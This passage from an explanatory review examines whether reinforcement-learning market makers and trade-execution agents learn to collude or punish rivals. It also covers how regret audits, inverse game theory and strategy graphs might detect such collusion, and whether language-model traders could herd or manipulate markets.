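| Colliard and colleagues | Q-learning | Nothing in the one-round version | Markup, close to zero with ten dealers | Impossible |
| Onger and Foscari | No internal regret | Past results, as it keeps learning | Competitive as the tick shrinks | Ruled out by the learning rule |

In real markets, too, a market maker may not know who undercut it. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022) points out that punishment is unclear when market makers cannot observe one another's actions, especially if there are several competitors.

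Colliard's dealers charged high prices even without memory, whereas Dou and colleagues found that speculators' excess profits disappeared when they could no longer see the last price. The two results may have different causes. Colliard's dealers faced random clients and payoffs, and this noise could have led to high prices through faulty learning. Dou and colleagues ran their test in a market with little noise, where the speculators' high profits had depended on threats.

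This explanation doesn't fully account for the different effects of noise in the two studies. Over-pruning became more profitable for Dou's speculators as noise increased, but Colliard and colleagues found smaller markups when the asset's payoff was more volatile, which also makes dealers' profits noisier. More volatility also increases dealers' losses to informed clients, so the two kinds of noise may affect learning differently, but neither study separates these effects.

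Researchers also disagree about how likely these outcomes are outside simulations. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes experiments with memoryless learners, in which high prices seemed to arise only when all the agents used the same algorithm and started learning at the same time. Prices also rose very slowly, and the researchers who ran the experiments concluded that this outcome was exceedingly unlikely in financial markets. Han likewise suggests that real market makers may have avoided it because their algorithms differ. The simulations by Han, Cont and Xiong, and Colliard and colleagues all train similar learners together from the start, so they cannot show how often wide spreads would last if a different program entered the market.

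## Do trade-execution algorithms punish a rival that sells early?

Programs that sell large holdings can notice a breach more easily than most of the simulated market makers, because a rival's sales push down the price they all receive. A study from October 2026 found that such programs do retaliate, though in a very simple market with two sellers and almost no random price movement.

### Selling a large holding in pieces

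Optimal execution is the problem of selling or buying a large quantity by a deadline at the lowest cost. The standard model, from *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999), distinguishes two effects of a sale. Temporary impact is the discount a seller accepts to find enough buyers at once, and it disappears by the next period. Permanent impact is a fall in the price that lasts at least until the whole holding is sold.

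The cost measure is implementation shortfall, the value of the holding at the opening price minus the cash raised by selling it. If 100 units open at $10 each and sell for $987 in total, the shortfall is $13.

Selling everything immediately has a known but high cost. Selling in equal pieces costs less on average, but the price may move in the meantime. A lone seller that is indifferent to this risk minimizes its average cost by selling the same amount in every period, because temporary impact costs four times as much on a sale of 20 units as on a sale of 10. The learning agents discussed below are all indifferent to risk, so any of them would sell evenly if it were the only seller.

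### Why two sellers race each other

With two sellers and periods of equal length, the price equations are:

price received = last mid price − a × (units both agents sell this period)

new mid price = last mid price − κ × (units both agents sell this period) + random shock

The temporary impact is a and the permanent impact is κ. Suppose, as an illustration, that both are $0.002 per unit, the mid price starts at $10, and A and B must each sell 100 units in two periods. Without random shocks, the shortfalls are:

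| | B sells 50, then 50 | B sells 60, then 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells 50, then 50** | A $30.00, B $30.00 | A $31.00, B $29.20 |
| **A sells 60, then 40** | A $29.20, B $31.00 | A $30.40, B $30.40 |

If both sell evenly, they receive $9.80 a unit in the first period and $9.60 in the second. If A moves ten units forward, the first price drops to $9.78 and the second stays at $9.60. A gains 18 cents on each of those ten units and loses 2 cents on each of the other 50 it sells in the first period, for a net gain of 80 cents. B loses a dollar. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by selling early whatever the other does, but both receive less when both sell early than when neither does.

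*Episodic Liquidity Crises* (Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan) cites a case among human traders from August 2004, when Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes and, according to rival traders, bought some back at lower prices less than an hour later. The trades were legal, but other bond houses complained that Citigroup had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market. A trader can also profit from someone else's sale without a holding of its own. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) shows that when one trader has to sell, others sell too and buy back afterwards.

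In Carlin and colleagues' theory, large traders usually refrain from this because they expect to need the same favour later, but the restraint breaks down when the stakes are unusually high. The threat of losing that favour works only if the traders expect to meet again. The learning agents below train together for thousands of episodes, but when they trade they have no memory of earlier episodes, so any punishment has to happen before the current sale ends.

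### The two benchmarks

Schied and Zhang (2013), in *A state-constrained differential game arising in optimal portfolio liquidation*, proved that the continuous-time version of this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium when each seller fixes its schedule in advance. For two identical sellers that are indifferent to risk, the equilibrium holding at time t is

units left = starting units × [exp(β(T − t)) − 1] / [exp(βT) − 1], with β = κ / (3a)

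where T is the deadline. A larger permanent impact makes both sell sooner, because each one's sales act on the other like a falling price trend.

The main experiments use 100 units per agent, ten periods, an opening price of $10, a = 0.002 and κ = 0.001. The price equations then give these benchmarks:

| | First sale | Last sale | Shortfall per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell evenly | 10 | 10 | $13.00 |
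| Nash, schedules fixed in advance (formula above) | 19 | 4 | about $13.70 |
| Nash, each reacts to what the other has left | 27 | 2 | about $14.90 |

Selling at an even pace has the lowest joint cost, so it serves as the cooperative benchmark. In the last row, the agents compete by responding to each other's moves. An agent that sells early has less left to sell, which gives its rival less reason to hurry, so both start faster. The choice between the two Nash benchmarks matters because a shortfall of $14 is above one and below the other.

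The sellers' savings come at the expense of whoever buys from them. When they sell more slowly, the price also takes longer to reflect how much is for sale. But Carlin and colleagues point out that restraint avoids the volatility caused by racing to sell, so the effect on the rest of the market is less clear than when sellers of ordinary goods raise prices.

### Costs below Nash, cause unknown

Fabrizio Lillo and Andrea Macrì were the first to report learning agents that beat the Nash benchmark in this game. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024; journal publication 2026), they trained pairs of deep Q-learners, which use a neural network instead of a Q-table. Each agent received the time, its own remaining holding and the latest mid price. They ran the training 20 times at each of three levels of price noise.

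With almost no noise, most runs ended with both agents' average costs between the cooperative and Nash levels. With moderate noise, only about half did. In most of the others, one agent sold faster and paid less than at the Nash equilibrium, while the slower one paid more. The average schedule across all runs was close to even selling, which obscures the many pairs in which one agent gained at the other's expense.

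Costs stayed low even at the highest noise level, where a typical random shock was one cent. An extra sale of ten units also moves the mid price by one cent, so an agent could hardly have told from a single price whether its rival had doubled its sales. Retaliation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the low costs in that market.

Selling at an even pace is also what an agent would do if it ignored its rival. The training method may have encouraged it, because agents experimented with random sale sizes centred on the amount that would sell the rest of the holding evenly. Lillo and Macrì checked this by centring the experiments on the Nash schedule instead and got a similar average result, but they did not test for punishment.

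The paper's benchmark doesn't match its simulator, but the finding still holds. The benchmark is an equilibrium from Schied and Zhang, which assumes that an agent's temporary impact depends on both agents' sales. In the simulator, it depends only on the agent's own sales. The correct equilibrium for the simulator involves faster selling and higher costs than the benchmark, so agents with costs below the benchmark also do better than the correct equilibrium.

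### Does memory make the difference?

In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (May 2026), Koulouris and Campajola varied what the agents could react to. They made temporary impact depend on both agents' sales, had the agents trade simultaneously instead of in random order, and no longer centred their experiments on even selling.

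Agents that had to commit to a full schedule before trading began settled at the Nash equilibrium. Deep Q-learners that saw the time, their own holding and the current price settled close to it. An analysis of one of these networks showed that the price had almost no influence on its decisions. The researchers then redesigned the network to give the price more weight, but only a few of the ten runs ended with both agents below the Nash cost.

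When the agents could also see the earlier prices in the episode and their own past sales, many runs instead ended with both agents below the Nash cost, and the share of such episodes tended to rise during training. The agents started near the Nash schedule, slowed down in the middle and sped up again as the deadline approached. Training for up to 60,000 episodes instead of 10,000 did not lead them to sell evenly or return to Nash.

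Low costs can be misleading, because agents can achieve them without punishing a rival. In one control, the researchers switched to a market like Lillo and Macrì's, where temporary impact depends only on an agent's own sales. Agents with fixed schedules also ended below the Nash cost there, although they could not react to anything. Their schedules matched the Nash equilibrium of the other market.

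The evidence that memory is the cause is good but incomplete. With almost no noise, an agent can already work out how much its rival has sold in total from the current price and its own holding. Memory adds only the timing of those sales, so it adds nothing when only one period has passed. The network with memory also had a different design, which may have helped it learn better in general.

The reward also complicates the interpretation because, as printed, it subtracts an extra a × (units sold)² from each agent in every period, on top of the temporary impact already included in the price. This penalty favours even selling. By the price equations, two agents that competed perfectly under this reward, with schedules fixed in advance, would have a shortfall of about $13.30, below the $13.70 benchmark. The agents without memory had the same reward and stayed near the benchmark, so the penalty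 alone can't explain the difference between them and the agents with memory. But the agents with memory may simply have become better at maximising the reward they were given.

### Forcing an early sale

In October, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) removed the extra charge and tested for punishment in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*. They trained ten pairs of agents for 40,000 episodes each, using proximal policy optimisation and the same kind of memory. Agents could not see their rivals' sales or holdings. In all ten pairs, both agents' costs ended below the Nash cost and above the cost of even selling. This Nash benchmark was the higher one, in which agents can react to each other, so the result is easier to obtain than the one in May.

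The reason did not seem to be too little experimentation. During training, the agents tried selling both more and less than the Nash amount in every period, and their joint costs repeatedly came close to the Nash level.

The researchers then adapted the imposed-deviation test that Calvano and colleagues had used on pricing programs:

1. They averaged the sales of all 20 trained agents to get one typical schedule.
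2. They trained ten new agents against a seller that followed this schedule whatever happened. All ten found a way to pay less than they would have by following it themselves.
3. They averaged the new agents' sales and kept only the first one as the deviation.
4. They returned to the original pairs, switched off learning and forced one agent to make that first sale. From the second period onwards it followed its own policy again, and its rival did so throughout.

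The rival sold more than usual in periods two to five and less afterwards. The extra selling lowered the price while the deviating agent still had most of its holding to sell.

To test whether the rival's response was a deterrent, the researchers compared three costs for the deviating agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its cost is $13.80 if nobody deviates, $13.79 if it deviates and its rival carries on as before, and $13.81 if it deviates and the rival responds. The agent gains one cent by deviating but loses two cents from the response, so it ends up one cent worse off. In the experiment, the loss exceeded the gain in all 10,000 cases.

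Those cases combine ten pairs, two choices of which agent deviates, and 500 test episodes. The 500 episodes are practically identical because there is almost no noise and no random choice, so there are only about 20 different cases. All of them still went the same way, which is notable.

The trained agents sold faster when their rival had already sold more, which is the study's best evidence that they had learned something other than competition. Ordinary competition would have slowed them down. In the Nash equilibrium where agents react to each other, an agent with nine periods left sells about 0.14 units less for every extra unit its rival has already sold, because a rival with less left to sell will push later prices down less.

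### The size of the response

A further check asks whether the rival changed its behaviour enough to account for the loss. It measures the share of the rival's holding that moved to a different period:

share moved = sum of absolute changes in the rival's sales / (2 × rival's starting holding)

A rival that sells 0.05 units more in each of four periods and 0.2 units less later has moved 0.2 per cent of its 100 units to earlier periods. The researchers calculate that if the deviating agent sells about ten units per period, moving one of the rival's units from period ten to period two costs the agent 8 cents, so moving 0.2 units costs it at most 1.6 cents.

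The share moved was large enough in every run. But this check adds no independent evidence to the comparison of gain and loss, because if the response cost more than the deviation gained, the rival must have changed its sales by enough to cause that loss. The check was more useful in its original setting. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) used a similar measure to detect retaliation and train agents not to retaliate.

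The rival's extra sales came to less than about a tenth of a unit per period. By the calculation above, they probably cost the deviating agent no more than three cents directly, compared with a shortfall of over $13 and a holding worth $1,000. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny response can deter a tiny deviation, but not what the agents would do if a rival sold half its holding in the first period.

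### Punishment that costs almost nothing

Punishing others usually costs the punisher money, as when firms lose profits in a price war or people pay to punish others in laboratory experiments. Here, an algorithm whose rival sold early had almost the same average cost whether it responded or kept to its usual schedule. Koulouris and Campajola see this as a way for agents to enforce cooperation without sacrificing anything.

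However, the researchers sampled thousands of schedules close to the rival's own and found some that would have lowered its cost while doing less harm to the deviating agent. The rival therefore gave up some profit compared with its best reply, though almost none compared with doing nothing. This could reflect a willingness to punish, or a learning error in a situation that the agents rarely met by the end of training.

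Theory gives some reason to suspect an error. Both agents must sell whatever they have left in the tenth and last period, so neither can punish a breach in period nine. If both expect to compete in period nine whatever happens, a breach in period eight also goes unpunished, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Perfectly rational agents that could work out each other's holdings from the price would therefore compete from the first period. The trained agents' restraint must rest on policies that are not fully optimal, though it could still last if neither agent finds better ones.

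The training history is consistent with deterrence but doesn't prove it. First sales close to the tested deviation became more common until about episode 18,000 and then less common, as did cases in which the rival responded by selling more. We would expect this pattern if agents tried deviating, suffered for it and stopped. But the researchers also reduced random experimentation over the first 30,000 episodes, which would make unusual first sales rarer even without punishment.

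### What the test left out

The researchers tested one deviation, in one period, and designed it against the average schedule of all the agents, so it may not be the most profitable one against any particular pair. A better-planned deviation might still be profitable, as was often the case in the pricing experiments. Testing a late deviation would be especially informative, since the rival would have little time to respond.

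Another useful test would be to force one agent to sell less than usual at the start. If the other agents also sold faster after that, their response to an early sale would look more like a reaction to any unfamiliar price and less like punishment. The same doubt arose about the pricing programs.

Noise is probably the most serious obstacle outside simulations. The random shocks in the October study had a standard deviation of a billionth of a dollar, so even a very small extra sale was visible in the price. At the moderate noise level in Lillo and Macrì's experiments, a typical shock is as large as the permanent effect of selling one extra unit, and would usually hide a smaller extra sale. With more than two sellers, selling faster as punishment would also hurt those that had not deviated. Koulouris and Campajola leave stronger noise, more agents and other deviations to future work.

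## Can observed trading show whether agents are colluding?

Koulouris and Campajola could force an early sale because they controlled both agents. An outsider with only a record of orders can't do that, and reward inference wouldn't distinguish the colluding pricing programs and speculators in the earlier experiments from competitors, because both maximise only their own profit. Collusion depends on how each agent responds to the others, which a reward function doesn't describe.

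### Caution or collusion?

In the earlier illustration, market makers A and B share 100 trades a period. Each earns 150 ticks if both quote 3, and either could earn 200 by undercutting to 2. Now suppose that each trade also carries a risk that the market maker values at 1.5 ticks. The profits become:

| | B quotes 2 | B quotes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A quotes 2** | A 25, B 25 | A 50, B 0 |
| **A quotes 3** | A 0, B 50 | A 75, B 75 |

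Undercutting now earns 50 instead of 75, so both can quote 3 without any threat of retaliation. Both quoting 3 is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so it is competitive by the usual benchmark, even though investors still pay 3 ticks. Any risk cost of at least 1 tick has this effect.

An observer who fits a reward to A alone treats B's quote of 3 as fixed. A then seems to accept 150 ticks in every period when it could earn 200, which makes sense only if A has a risk cost of 1 tick or more. The observer would therefore conclude that A is cautious, even if A had no risk cost and didn't undercut B because it feared retaliation or had never learned that undercutting is more profitable.

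These explanations predict different responses to a price cut. Suppose B quotes 2 once and then goes back to 3 for good, and that a cautious A expects B to repeat its last quote:

| Period | B | A, cautious | A, punishing | A, undervalues undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The cautious A matches the cut and goes back up when B does. The punishing A stays low for longer, and no fixed risk cost explains its behaviour in every period. Quoting 3 when the rival quotes 3 implies a cost of at least 1 tick, while quoting 2 when the rival quotes 3 implies a cost of at most 1 tick.

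But a prompt return doesn't rule out punishment. A market maker with no risk cost that plays tit for tat, copying its rival's last quote, produces exactly the figures in the cautious column. B would gain 50 ticks by undercutting this market maker, then lose 150 in the next period.

Real price cuts are also harder to interpret than forced ones. If B cut its quote because the market had become less risky, A could keep its own quote low for the same reason rather than to punish B. And if the threat of punishment works perfectly, nobody undercuts, so the trading record contains no responses to undercutting.

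### Inferring both objectives at once

Inverse game theory looks for payoffs that would make the observed behaviour of all the players an equilibrium. Payoffs of zero everywhere always qualify, so researchers usually assume a formula with a few unknown parameters, such as the risk cost here. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, set up the search as a contest. One side chooses the parameters and the other chooses a deviation for each player. They compete over

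exploitability = sum over players of (profit from deviating − actual profit)

which the first side tries to make small and the second tries to make large. Goktas and colleagues prove that standard optimisation methods can solve this problem efficiently for a broad class of games, including many that unfold over time.

If A and B both quote 3 and have the same risk cost c, each could gain 50 − 50c by undercutting. Exploitability is 60 at c = 0.4 and zero whenever c is at least 1, so someone using the method would conclude that both market makers are cautious.

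The answer changes if the observer treats each market maker's whole rule as its strategy. If both follow the rule "quote 3 until somebody undercuts, then quote 2 forever", exploitability is also zero with no risk cost, provided the discount factor is at least 0.5. Fitting both market makers together therefore helps only if the observer knows how each would respond to events that may never have happened.

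Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that observing one equilibrium reveals little about the agents' rewards. Their example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can catch a hare alone. With the risk cost included, A and B are playing a stag hunt in which choosing 3 corresponds to hunting the stag. Seeing both hunt the stag shows only that neither would gain by switching alone, but puts no limit on what they would earn if both switched. For A and B, this unknown payoff is the profit from a price war, which determines how effective a threat of retaliation is.

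Freihaut and Ramponi address this by assuming entropy regularisation, which means that players also value randomness and so choose every action some of the time. This lets an observer learn about combinations that strict equilibrium play would never produce. Even then, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) finds that the data identify a unique reward only under certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, its method recovers a set of possible rewards.

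The data requirements also grow quickly with the number of agents. One of Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantees requires a number of observations proportional to the number of possible action combinations. Two market makers with eight possible quotes each have 64 combinations, and five have 32,768.

### Inferring what a trader expects

A market maker's choice also depends on what it thinks its rival will do next. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in a single agent's problem when the observer knows neither the agent's rewards nor its beliefs about what follows each action. With four possible pairs of last quotes and two actions, there are 37 unknowns, but the record provides only four independent probabilities, one for each pair of quotes.

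Economists often reduce the unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs match what happens. This helps little if nobody ever undercuts, because the record doesn't show what would follow. Researchers can also treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, then inferred what the servers believed about their chances.

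An investigator with access to a trading program could likewise read its reward from the code. Suppose A's reward is profit with no risk cost, and its discount factor is 0.95. Undercutting once would earn 50 extra ticks now, while permanent retaliation would cost the equivalent of 950 ticks today. A should not undercut if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above about 5 per cent. This reasoning still assumes that A acts sensibly on its beliefs. A learner that undervalues undercutting would quote 3 too, so the investigator would also have to check whether B really retaliates.

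### Testing choices for consistency

Revealed-preference tests check whether any stable objective could explain a set of choices, without estimating one first. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and someone buys 2 apples and 4 pears for $10. The next day the prices are reversed, and the same person buys 4 apples and 2 pears, again for $10. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8. The person therefore chose each basket over a cheaper alternative that they chose on the other day, and no stable preferences can explain both purchases if the person always prefers more fruit to less.

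Afriat's theorem states that some such preference fits a finite record if and only if the record contains no contradictory cycles of this kind. Krishnamurthy (2025) uses the theorem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* to study radars that adapt to their targets. He also considers whether several radars are coordinating, meaning that none could do better without another doing worse.

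In the illustration, a test for that kind of coordination would not distinguish caution from collusion, because quoting 3 gives A and B their highest joint profit with the risk cost (150, against 50 for any other pair of quotes) and without it (300, against 200). Krishnamurthy's observer can also probe a radar and watch its response, which is closer to an imposed-deviation test. But the monograph discusses how a radar could hide its objective from such an observer, and a trading firm that expected an investigation might try the same.

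### Agents that are still learning

Methods based on equilibrium assume that the agents have finished learning. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews an alternative that Nekipelov and colleagues developed in 2015 for online advertising auctions, where bids often move in cycles. This method assumes only that a bidder has low regret, meaning no single fixed bid would have earned the bidder much more. The analyst finds every combination of regret and the bidder's value for the item that fits the data, then typically picks the one with the lowest regret.

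For A, the unknown is the risk cost, c, rather than a bidder's value. If B always quotes 3, regret must be at least 50 − 50c, so the data fit a risk cost of 0 with a regret of 50, a cost of 0.5 with a regret of 25, or a cost of 1 with no regret. Choosing the lowest regret means choosing a cost of 1 or more, so this method would also misclassify a colluding market maker as a cautious one.

Hartline cites work by Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) in which the method predicted advertisers' bids under changed conditions better than conventional methods did. But predicting bids is a different task from detecting collusion, and the method's assumption of low regret rules out much of the behaviour an investigator would be looking for.

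### Auditing for regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) uses regret to test sellers' behaviour without trying to infer their motives. It considers a seller competitive if its prices are close to the best response to the market it faced. Its measure is calibrated regret, the profit a seller missed by not swapping each price for a better one, which is the same as Onger and Foscari's internal regret.

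The audit has four steps:

1. The algorithm logs the price it posted in each round, the quantity it sold and the probability it had given to each price.
2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices.
3. The auditor calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and takes the lowest result.
4. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error and compares the total with a threshold.

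The second step relies on the algorithm's own experiments. Suppose A quotes 2 in a random 5 per cent of periods and wins all 100 trades each time. The auditor counts each of those periods as 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 trades and every other period as zero, so the average across all periods is the correct 100.

Regret is calculated with B's quotes held fixed, so an A that always quotes 3 and has no risk cost fails with a regret of 50, whether it correctly expects retaliation or undervalues undercutting. Hartline and colleagues intend this, because they regard equilibria that depend on punishment as collusive and see no good reason for a firm to use an algorithm that optimises badly. A failed audit therefore shows that the seller did not compete effectively, but not whether it colluded.

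A weaker test, which compares the seller's earnings only with what the best single price would have earned, can miss collusion. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 under competition, but the second charges 0.66. The first recognises buyers with low valuations and charges them 0.30, but matches the rival's 0.66 for everyone else. The first seller passes the weaker test because no single price would have earned it more. It still fails the calibrated test, since it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

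Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that the weaker test can fail even without such private information. One seller can lead a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm into prices above the competitive level, and both sellers still pass. At least one of them would not pass the calibrated test.

### What the audit can miss

The original audit required an algorithm to try every price occasionally. The 2025 version drops this condition but makes the assumption least favourable to the algorithm about untried prices. If a market maker with no risk cost always quotes 3, the auditor assumes that a quote of 2 would have won all 100 trades, which happens to be correct. But if both market makers always quote 2, the auditor must assume that A would have kept its 50 trades at 3. A then appears to have a regret of 50, whatever its risk cost,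 and fails although it is competing perfectly. To pass, A has to quote 3 occasionally and show that it wins no trades at that price.

Uncertainty about costs creates the opposite problem. A's regret from always quoting 3 is 25 at a risk cost of 0.5 ticks, but zero at 1 tick or more. The audit uses the plausible cost most favourable to A, so if the auditor considers a risk cost of 1 tick plausible, A passes whether it is cautious, colluding or mistaken.

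Hartline and colleagues found this effect in simulations with two Q-learners that had no memory. The sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. The first seller's true cost was 0.1, at which its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, its regret was only about 0.003. The seller would therefore pass if the regulator thought a cost of 0.3 was possible. (This comparison leaves out the margin for error. By the paper's formula, that margin would be so large after the simulation's million rounds that the seller would have failed for lack of data.)

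The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

T = 2 log(2k² / α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1 / π + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, α the permitted chance of error and π the lowest probability with which the algorithm uses any of its prices. The audit passes a seller with regret up to r and fails one with regret above 2r. For A, with two quotes, a 5 per cent chance of error, r = 0.2 ticks per available trade and a quote of 2 in 5 per cent of periods, this comes to about 4 million periods. At one period a second, that is 172 trading days. If A quoted 2 only 1 per cent of the time, it would take about 16 years. The formula gives a sufficient number, so fewer rounds might do in practice, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the audit suits markets with very frequent transactions.

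Trading meets that condition but fits the audit's assumptions less well. The audit assumes a fixed cost per unit, but a market maker's risk cost changes with its inventory and volatility. Adverse selection is another problem because changing a quote may attract clients with different information as well as change the number of trades.

### Querying the program itself

In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) assume that an auditor can query the finished pricing programs. The auditor enters every possible pair of last prices, records the prices the programs would charge next, and draws an arrow from each pair to the one that follows. The resulting strategy graph shows how the programs would respond to price cuts that may never have happened in the market.

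Suppose A and B both use win-stay, lose-shift, the rule from Bertrand and colleagues' proof. In the graph, both undercutting states lead to the state "both quote 2", which leads back to both quoting 3. This makes "both quote 2" a bottleneck. If A and B instead always quote 2, every state leads directly to "both quote 2", and there is no bottleneck.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano's pricing game and measured bottlenecks, the number of states leading directly to the final prices, and the average length of the path back. Each measure's correlation with the profit index was between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value, so each accounts for roughly a third to just under half of the variation in the index. The profit index can also be high by mistake, so these correlations don't show that the measures detect punishment.

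The measures ignore how high the prices are, which means that a pair that always quotes 3 has the same graph as one that always quotes 2. They also miss permanent punishment, because the collusive state is then cut off from the rest of the graph. Of 101 equilibria in a three-price version of the game, 28 appeared competitive, and 27 of these contained collusion of this kind. Applied to A and B, the two approaches would give these results:

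| Why both quote 3 | Regret audit, true cost known | Regret audit, cost of 1.5 plausible | Bottleneck in strategy graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk cost of 1.5 | Pass | Pass | No |
| Permanent punishment | Fail | Pass | No |
| Brief punishment, then return | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| Undervalued undercutting | Fail | Pass | No |

### Which methods have met trading data?

None of these studies tests for collusion in orders from a financial exchange. The E-Mini study used such orders, but it inferred each trader's reward separately.

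| Method | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient inverse multi-agent learning | Simulated markets, Spanish electricity prices | Recovering valuations, forecasting prices |
| Inference from low regret | Online advertising auctions, experiments with people | Inferring values, predicting bids |
| Revealed-preference tests | Radar examples | Detecting stable objectives and coordination |
| Regret audit | Simulated sellers | Detecting uncompetitive pricing |
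| Strategy graphs | Simulated sellers | Detecting collusion |

Goktas and colleagues' method forecast Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical technique. This is evidence that the fitted model is useful, but many different payoffs could produce equally good forecasts.

Qian and Yu's study of experimental double auctions is the closest work to an order book with human traders, but it did not look for collusion. They avoided inverse game theory because equilibria become intractable to compute when traders have private information and make many decisions in sequence. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would have required a separate policy for each of hundreds of participants.

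An exchange would have an advantage over an auditor of ordinary shops because its records show the competing quotes at every moment. Under price priority, it could often work out which incoming orders a tighter quote would have won, so it would depend less on the algorithm's own experiments. But the records would not show which additional orders a narrower spread would have attracted, or how the other market makers would have responded.

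## Can learning traders destabilise or manipulate a market?

Traders that collude mostly harm other investors by competing less aggressively. Learning traders could also do harm by selling heavily at the same time, or by moving the price to profit from how others react. Even when no trader misbehaves, the combination of participants and rules can make a market unstable. Simulations give some support to all three possibilities, but the clearest results come from markets where some traders react in ways that others can exploit.

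### When traders react alike

Suppose ten funds each sell a block of shares once the price falls to a certain level, and each sale lowers the price by 50 cents. The price starts at $100 and bad news takes it to $99. If the funds' selling levels are $99, $98, $97 and so on, one fund sells, the price falls to $98.50, and the selling stops. If all ten funds use $99, they all sell and the price falls to $94. A record of smaller price falls would look the same in both markets, because no fund in either sells above $99.

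Funds can end up with the same selling level without knowing about one another, for example because they trained their programs on the same price history or rely on the same language model. Sharing a model also stops errors from cancelling out. If N traders each misjudge an asset's value by a random amount with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

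σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N]

With 100 traders and unrelated errors, this is 1 per cent of a single trader's variance. If ρ is 0.3, it is about 31 per cent, and adding more traders cannot bring it below 30 per cent.

Sales can then lower the price and trigger more sales. If every 1 per cent fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further k per cent, an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to 1 / (1 − k) per cent, which is 2 per cent when k is 0.5 and 5 per cent when k is 0.8. k is higher when more traders respond to the same fall.

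This arithmetic assumes that similar programs sell when the price falls, but they might equally well buy. Henning and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a type of laboratory market where human traders often produce bubbles. The models used a narrower range of strategies than people do, yet they kept the price close to the asset's true value and produced only weak bubbles. However, the models had enough information to work out that value. If they had shared a wrong estimate, the same uniformity could have kept the price away from the true value.

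Firms that use the same language model could still trade against each other if they give it different strategies. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a stock market with an order book in which language models with different strategies, information and starting wealth compete. The models consistently followed their assigned strategies. Firms with different models might therefore move together if their instructions are similar.

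### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is studying some of these questions with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. The researchers compare the agents' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, under controlled conditions. They want to know how the agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated.

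According to its poster, *Project Logos*, the project also aims to examine whether the agents amplify price moves under stress and to explore interventions that might change their behaviour. The partners plan to produce a proof of concept and a report. When BIS last updated the project's page, on 4 June 2026, it listed the work as ongoing and gave no findings.

The result of the comparison with rule-based managers will depend on the rules chosen. If ten managers all followed one rule, their trades would be perfectly correlated, and language models would look diverse beside them. To attribute herding to a shared model, the researchers would also have to show that agents built on different models trade less alike when given the same news and instructions. Otherwise the news itself could explain the correlation.

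Even clear findings about language models might not apply to the market makers and execution programs in the earlier experiments. Those agents learn from the rewards from their own trades, whereas a language model starts with tendencies learned from its training text. Two language models could therefore react alike before either had learned anything from trading.

### Misleading orders

Spoofing means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade, to give a false impression of supply or demand. An agent rewarded only for profit has no reason to treat a misleading order differently from a genuine one. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof. They also modelled pinging, in which a trader sends small orders to discover whether larger hidden ones are waiting. They treat both practices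 as manipulation, although the two differ in legal status.

Consider a market maker that holds too many shares and wants to attract buyers. If other traders take a long queue of buy orders as a sign that the price will rise, the market maker can gain by making the queue look longer. But somebody may sell to it, which would leave it with even more shares. Misleading orders therefore pay on average only if

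increase in chance of selling × gain from selling > chance of unwanted purchase × cost of unwanted purchase

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the misleading orders raise the chance of a sale by 10 percentage points and a sale is worth 2 ticks, so the left-hand side is 0.2. With a 5 per cent chance of an unwanted purchase that costs 3 ticks, the right-hand side is 0.15 and manipulation is worthwhile. If the market maker dislikes inventory more and puts the cost at 5 ticks, the right-hand side rises to 0.25 and manipulation is no longer worthwhile.

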